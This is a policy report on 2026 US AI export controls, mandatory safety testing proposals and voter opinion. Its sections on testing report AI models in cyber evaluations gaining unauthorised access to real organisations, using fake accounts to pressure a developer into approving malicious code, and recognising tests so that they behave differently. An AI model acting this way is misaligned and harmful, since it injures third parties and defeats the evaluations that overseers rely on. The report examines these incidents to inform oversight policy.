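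The House could vote on the defence bill in the week of its release, but the Senate and the president would also have to approve it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This improves the chances of any measure that stays in the text, but lawmakers can still remove measures. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final version of an earlier defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

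### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

An export control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. It required the company to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that made government vetting of new models voluntary.

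The order stretched export law in two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which the department had never done before. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The November rule on data centres avoids part of this problem because it controls how data centres use their chips.

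One of the order's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, the department let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a June 30 letter ended the licence requirement for both models.

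The order was an attempt to address a safety problem with a tool for controlling rivals' access. Officials were reportedly worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. An American criminal could have done that as easily as a foreign one, yet the order by itself left Americans free to use the models. Anthropic also said the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models, which the order did not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

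### How much computing power the controls deny China

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

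The estimate compares only two sites, and a Chinese developer can combine several sites or rent capacity abroad. It also can't show how much of the gap export controls caused. Huawei would probably trail Nvidia even without the controls, although Chinese companies could then have filled their data centres with Nvidia chips.

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a claim by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier to spread across separate groups of chips than training a new frontier model, which can require tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's chips are good enough for one important job, but China may still have too few of them, as Epoch AI's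 estimate suggests.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what the controls achieve. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are much closer to the leading American models than one might expect from a fourteenfold difference in hardware. Developers can learn from published research and make better use of the chips they have. The controls may therefore do less to limit the quality of China's best model than to limit how many people can use Chinese AI and how many experiments Chinese researchers can run.

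The January rule has had little effect on sales. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). According to Roll Call, the licences the department granted in May attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter.

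American licensing terms delayed some shipments, but Beijing had also told its technology companies to pause their orders. Anyone estimating how much export controls cost American companies therefore can't assume that China would buy every chip it was allowed to. Khawam values the Chinese market at tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear, but sales on that scale would need Beijing's consent as well as Washington's.

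Nobody knows the scale of smuggling. Advanced chips have reached China through third countries, and the Trump administration has tried to stop shipments of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, by this route. Seizures and prosecutions are a poor guide because they reflect only the chips that officials find. An increase in either could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. Officials added five countries to the licensing rules, which suggests they considered the problem serious, but smugglers may respond by using other countries.

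### The dispute among specialists

The specialists who argue about export controls in the press and before Congress speak as individuals, so their arguments are more informative than a count of their positions, which would not show what the profession thinks.

Supporters of strict controls say that computing power is what China lacks most. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the shortage of advanced chips was the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese specialists agree that the shortage is serious. Mainly because of it, Alibaba's top AI scientist saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years.

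Supporters also doubt that the government can enforce conditions on a sale. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security point out that buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented links to the Chinese military. McGuire concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, makes the main argument for selling American chips to China. He argues that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei and Cambricon, whose growing sales will help them improve. He also argues that selling earns American companies revenue and keeps some US influence over the hardware that Chinese AI depends on. Industry groups add that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products.

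Beijing's behaviour weakens Sacks's argument. It has reportedly required companies to buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones, which suggests it will support Huawei whatever the United States does. McGuire thinks China's reluctance to buy is a negotiating tactic. If so, the tiny sales in the second quarter suggest China is willing to wait. Sacks could reply that American policy made China so determined. The United States banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later, and few governments would want to depend on such an unpredictable supplier.

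Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose, as an invented example, that Chinese factories make 450,000 H200-equivalent chips this year, and that China would import another 900,000 in each later year if it could. Suppose also that Chinese production grows by 40% a year with imports, but by 60% under a ban because Huawei gets more customers.

| | Next year | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
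|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips with imports | 1.53 million | 1.78 million | 2.13 million | 2.63 million | 3.32 million |
| New chips under a ban | 0.72 million | 1.15 million | 1.84 million | 2.95 million | 4.72 million |

Under the ban, China would get fewer chips for three years and more from the fourth, and after five years its total would be almost the same as without the ban. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within three years could reasonably support the ban, while someone who expects a longer contest could oppose it, even if they agreed on all the numbers.

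The example also shows why supporters of chip controls want equipment controls too. A chip ban is much more likely to backfire without them. If the MATCH Act held growth in Chinese chip production at 40% a year despite the ban, China's chip supply would never reach the level it would have reached with imports.

Both sides include companies with money at stake. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, and American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He may well believe this, but the restrictions would also hurt his company's competitors.

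### China's draft controls

In July, China's government condemned the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On October 16, it proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would therefore not restrict the kind of remote access that the Commerce Department restricted in June.

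The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Americans could keep using the Chinese open-weight models they have, but Beijing would gain a way to hold back later ones. American businesses could then lose a cheap alternative to domestic models. The controls could also slow the spread of powerful models that can't be withdrawn once released, and China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims.

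## Mandatory testing in law and practice

No American law requires an AI developer to pass an outside safety test before releasing a model. Developers test their own models, and the federal government tests some of them, but only if the company agrees. The 71% of voters who supported mandatory tests in the AI Policy Institute's June poll were therefore supporting a requirement that doesn't yet exist. Proposals for such a requirement differ so much that someone could reasonably support one and oppose another.

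### Six decisions behind a testing law

Anyone drafting a testing law has to decide which models it covers, which dangers to test for, who runs the tests, what access the testers get, what result blocks a release and who enforces the decision. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills, the EU AI Act and companies' own policies. It finds growing agreement on the outline of frontier AI rules but not on definitions and scope. Such details have often delayed legislation.

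Most drafters identify models by the computing power used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wants a threshold a tenth of that, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it. Developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and covering it would require a new law.

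Anthropic's proposal would have testers look for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The FRONTIER Act leaves out the last. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Neither proposal would require tests for biased decisions or inaccurate information, although majorities of the public told Pew Research Center they were highly concerned about both.

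In the EU, developers test their own models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department, while the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private assessors. The testers' access matters as much as who they are. Testers who can only type questions into the finished product mostly learn how well its safeguards work. Switching the safeguards off shows what the model could do if they failed. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors the right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

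It is also hard to say what counts as failing a test. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a hypothetical model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass with a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. Many voters who support testing would probably be horrified by that. But a strict limit on risk could block a model that would have saved many lives.

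Two people who both support "mandatory testing" may want very different laws. One may want government scientists to check every popular chatbot for false information, and want those that do badly to be banned. The other may want a private firm to test whether models from a few large developers can help with biological weapons, and want each developer to decide whether to release its model.

### Rules in force

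On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

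Under the accord, the auditor checks the company's controls, which is different from testing a model. A developer could choose undemanding controls, follow them perfectly and receive a good report. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. However, the accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

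In practice, federal testing takes place under an executive order of June 2, 2026, which provides for early government access to frontier models. The law firm Skadden advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of access when planning a release (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. A month is long enough for automated tests, but probably not for a study of whether a model helps volunteers carry out laboratory work.

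In August, officials met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to review the details of this voluntary programme. Goryachev (2026) says in a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that the threshold for models the programme covers is classified. If so, outsiders can't tell whether a company has left out a model it should have submitted.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, require outside testers or let the state stop a release. A company with weak tests could comply by describing them honestly. New York has its own frontier AI law, and in June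 a similar Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published that month by the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the three with a federal draft.

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer runs these tests itself, and no official has to approve the model before release, but the European Commission can carry out its own evaluation and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

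### Proposals for stronger rules

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill's requirements depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check that it had followed the framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework was good enough.

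Assessors would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. They would also examine models the company used only internally. But a company could release a model between reports. It would have to publish its own risk assessment by the release date, but wouldn't need anyone's approval.

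The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with the option to renew. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison. The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That limit might prevent a repeat of the June export order against Anthropic, although officials could argue that the order had a different purpose.

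The bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, and would probably displace the core of SB 53. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined would have overridden state rules on model development for three years while keeping federal testing voluntary.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to what most people probably imagine by "mandatory testing". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them. This is a weaker condition than having to pass the test. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the penalty for not complying at $1 million a day or more.

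In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it too would override state AI laws.

Anthropic's position became more demanding during 2026. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for moving from disclosure rules to mandatory tests like those for aircraft. In a framework published that month, Anthropic (2026) called for outside evaluators, public disclosure of results, and government power to block or delay a release. Amodei's November essay has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to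 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that the government be able to block risky training. That power would let it act before a dangerous model existed, whereas a test before release comes after the developer has built the model and may be using it internally.

| Rules | Status | Is a test compulsory? | Who sees the findings | Can the government stop a release? |
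|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | In force, voluntary | No, but an outsider audits the company's controls | The company's board | No |
| Federal testing under the June order | In force, voluntary | No | The government | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | The public, in summary | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, by the developer | Mainly regulators | Yes, though it doesn't approve models in advance |
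| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers follow their own published framework, and the largest need an outside assessor | The government, and the public with redactions | Only in an emergency |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Bill | Yes, by the Energy Department | The government | Yes, if the developer refuses testing |
| Amodei's outline and Anthropic's framework | Proposals | Yes, with outside testers | The government and the public | Yes, and it could also block risky training |

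### What a pass shows

If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network, that is proof that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that the testers did not find a way to make it succeed with the time and access they had.

Part of the problem is chance. A model can respond differently each time it attempts a task, so testers may miss a rare behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously in a share r of runs, and the testers carry out n independent runs, the chance that they never see the behaviour is

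P(missed) = (1 − r)ⁿ

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the cyberattack abilities of Claude Mythos 5 in 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Testing with 43 runs would almost never miss behaviour this common but could easily miss rarer behaviour.

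| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that 43 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 11% | 59 |
| 1% | 65% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |

A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses. This estimate assumes that the test resembles real use. Testers may not think of the instructions or software tools that bring out a model's full ability, and many more people will look for them after release.

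A failed test can also mislead if the test is unrealistic. A model may fail because it answers exam questions about viruses correctly, yet still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Regulators who block a release on the basis of such a test could be delaying a harmless product.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected the test. Either could produce a better score, so the score alone can't show which explanation is right.

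The difference matters for anyone relying on a pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of those without ever failing a safe one. The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

If half of the dangerous models that would have been caught recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 35% of dangerous models, and the chance doubles to about 14%. The tester would see more passes and might conclude that models were getting safer.

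A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In four incidents Anthropic examined, the models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack them more freely than it would attack a real company. Testers therefore can't avoid the problem just by telling the model about the test.

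### Missing standards and scarce testers

Lawmakers can require a test before anyone has agreed how to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a federal testing system would need measurement methods and assessment bodies that do not exist yet. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents it covered.

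The FRONTIER Act deals with the lack of standards by having each prospective assessor propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would approve as part of the licence. Methods could then improve without a new law, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same company. Because developers would choose and pay their assessor, they would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The department could revoke an assessor's licence if a company the assessor had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, but people harmed by that company's model could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct.

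The bill also shows how much a law can depend on the supply of testers. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an assessor. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, these developers might not need an assessor until the second half of 2028. The duty to hire one would never begin if no organisation with enough capacity qualified for a licence.

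Assessors would have to be independent of the AI industry, which is sensible but rules out many of the people who know most about frontier models. The bill's drafters seem to have expected difficulties, since the bill would require an annual report to Congress on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they remain.

Few outside testers have much experience of this work. Anthropic asked METR, the non-profit that had earlier attacked its monitoring system, to review its test incidents. An organisation that a company hires repeatedly may find it harder to criticise that company, even if everyone involved is honest.

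### Tests that reached real systems

Testing can itself cause harm. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August.

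According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner had built all four tests. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left them online. They ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released models, as is usual in such tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, but judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

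The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a group that included the fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the wider search found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but it relied partly on an Anthropic model to find misconduct by other Anthropic models, so an independent check would be useful.

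The UK institute, a specialist government body, had connected Mythos 5 to the internet deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. This was its normal practice at the time. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and XenoSpectrum reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

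In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The tests therefore exposed dangerous behaviour that the company needed to know about, but outsiders suffered some of the harm.

Requiring more tests would create more opportunities for such accidents unless testers also had to contain the models they test. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules cover assessors' independence, methods and qualifications but do not specifically mention containment, although the department could add it. The bill does require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, argues that this would include any model that escaped its test environment. If so, the developer would have had to report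 the Hugging Face breach, though the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered it.

The 72 hours would start only when a company knew enough to believe that an incident had occurred. Anthropic found its four cases because it chose to search, and a company that never searched might have nothing to report. Requiring testers to monitor network traffic during every test would help companies notice incidents, and would have revealed the faulty connection much sooner.

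### Voluntary or compulsory

The case for voluntary testing rests on speed, expertise and flexibility. Between June and September 2026, the government arranged early access to models and six companies agreed to outside audits, while Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill remained a proposal. Developers also know their models better than any official. Testers can quickly change a bad method if no law prescribes it, as the UK institute did with internet access.

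Amodei adds that good practices can spread through competition. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also notes that the White House accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised. Amodei accepts that competition can also push companies towards lower standards. Anthropic benefits from this account of its influence.

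The main objection to voluntary testing is that companies can decline it, and those that agree still judge the results themselves. If government testers found a serious danger on the 29th day of the 30-day window, the developer could release the model the next day without breaking the programme's rules. The companies that most need testing are also the most likely to refuse it. Not all firms that signed the accord consider voluntary measures sufficient. Two months after signing it, Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

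Compulsory testing solves the problem of refusal, but not the problem of weak tests. A poor compulsory test could do harm if people trusted a pass. Compulsory access combined with flexible methods would keep much of the voluntary system's expertise and flexibility, but it would take longer to introduce and would give the officials who approve the methods a great deal of discretion. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach.

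Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework weaken that charge somewhat, because they would spare small developers the cost of complying.

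Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Trump could veto a bill. Any testing law he signed would probably be closer to his accord, with its audits of companies' own controls, than to a government test that a model had to pass before release.

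## What the gap means for policy and communication

Seven in ten likely voters supported mandatory safety tests in June 2026, but at the start of December no federal law required them. Delays like this are normal in American politics. Legislators have other priorities, hear constantly from organised interests, and may be wrong about what their voters want.

### How much majority opinion counts

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known American study of policy responsiveness, the link between public opinion and government action. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened about 43% of the time. At that rate, an off-switch law would have slightly worse than even odds of passing by mid-2030. This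 is a crude baseline, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals already on the national agenda.

Gilens and Page also concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no influence of their own after accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time. The researchers disagree about who has influence, but both sides accept that many popular proposals fail.

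One reason is that opponents can stop a proposal at any one of several stages, called veto points. Most federal bills need a majority in each chamber, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature.

Legislators have more reason to overcome these obstacles when voters might punish them for failing. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in several countries, argues that business usually wins when the public isn't paying attention, because politicians then defer to the people who know and care most about the subject. The technical details of an AI testing law are the kind of subject the public tends to ignore.

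Industry can also spend on elections. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, describes Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. A rival network, Public First, favours AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the two spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. About 42% of that was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, and other legislators may have concluded that sponsoring such a bill is risky, although he said the spending had drawn attention to AI.

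The networks were more cautious in the general election, when only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the source of these figures, links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Public hostility can evidently limit how an industry spends its money, even when few people vote on the issue.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

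Between 1% and more than half of voters cared about AI in the midterms, depending on the question asked. The 1% figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder took part in the discussion that Mills reports. The highest figure comes from exit polls about data centres, described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Three other articles give results in between: Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

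| Poll | What it measured | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | What drove people's vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October (Reason) | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% |
| The Argument, May–June (Jain) | Voters' top two issues | AI | 6% |
| Gallup, October (EconoTimes) | Issues "extremely important" to the vote | Data-centre construction | 30% |
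| AP-NORC, October (EconoTimes) | The most important issues in the vote, several answers allowed | AI | 35% |
| Exit polls (CBS News) | Major factors in the vote | Data centres | Over half |

These results are compatible because people in the AP-NORC poll could name several issues. In that poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the Iran war, an average of at least three issues per person. A third of adults counted AI as one consideration among several, but it was the main one for hardly anyone. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), when voters had to choose a single issue on election day, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy.

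Even people who expect a catastrophe rarely make AI a priority. Jain reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. More than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all registered voters, left AI out of their top two issues. Of the 6% who put AI in their top two, only about a third can have thought extinction likely, so most must have had other reasons.

Voters also had little opportunity to choose between the parties on AI safety measures such as testing, but they could vote against data centres. Fortune reports that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres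 Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Local ballot measures gave people a more direct way to act. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 contests (Reason counts two losses instead of one). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have supported it. Unlike a bill in Congress, these measures didn't have to get past a committee, a filibuster or a veto. They show that opinion can take effect quickly when people vote on an issue directly, at least where opposition was strong enough to put it on the ballot.

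It is harder to say whether AI changed who won office. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who ran against data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Most Republicans backed by AI political committees lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans defeated by the time it published were AI boosters.

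That last figure means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were, we would expect 12 of any 15 to be boosters even if AI made no difference. Five of the defeated boosters represented districts among the ten toss-ups in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), where 81% of voters had preferred guardrails to no regulation. But toss-up seats are the first to change hands when a party does badly, and Trump's approval was 32% in one September poll.

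Some evidence points the other way. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed building a data centre in their community but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Politicians may still act as if AI had decided the election. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who lost, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Fear of a backlash can change policy even if the backlash would have been small. So far, though, that fear has mostly affected policy on buildings and electricity bills.

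### Preemption as a test case

Preemption means a federal law that bars states from making their own rules on a subject. The AI Policy Institute offered voters three options in its main June poll:

| Option | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Let states regulate until Congress passes federal rules | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
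| Let states set their own rules indefinitely | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 19% |

The institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested. This is slightly unfair, because the question divided people among three options, while most of its other questions had only two. The institute also adds the second and third options and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Someone who favours preemption could just as accurately add the first and second and report that 66% would accept federal rules replacing state ones at some point. Most voters reject removing state laws while there is nothing to replace them.

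In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on how courts rule and how much states fear losing the money. California's disclosure law took effect in January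 2026.

Proposals made in 2026, such as the FRONTIER Act, pair preemption of state laws with federal rules. This is closer to the option that half of voters chose, but the poll did not specify how strong the federal rules should be. A voter who wanted states to act "until Congress does" might be dismayed by a federal law weaker than the state law it replaced.

The outcome so far matches public opinion, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused it. The institute's poll came almost a year after the Senate vote, and governors and state attorneys general had their own reasons to defend their powers. Veto points also favoured the majority this time, because the public wanted to keep existing state laws and the unpopular side had to win at every stage to change them. Supporters of a mandatory test or an off switch must themselves win at every stage.

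### What politicians think voters want

Experts who judge political feasibility have to predict what politicians will do, and politicians act on what they believe voters want. If politicians underestimate support for a measure, experts may correctly predict that it will fail. Researchers and campaigners may then concentrate on weaker measures, so politicians hear little demand for the stronger one and have no reason to correct their mistake.

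American politicians make large mistakes about public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared 3,765 state politicians' estimates of their districts' opinions on nine issues with survey-based measures. Politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One probable reason is that conservative citizens were more likely to contact them.

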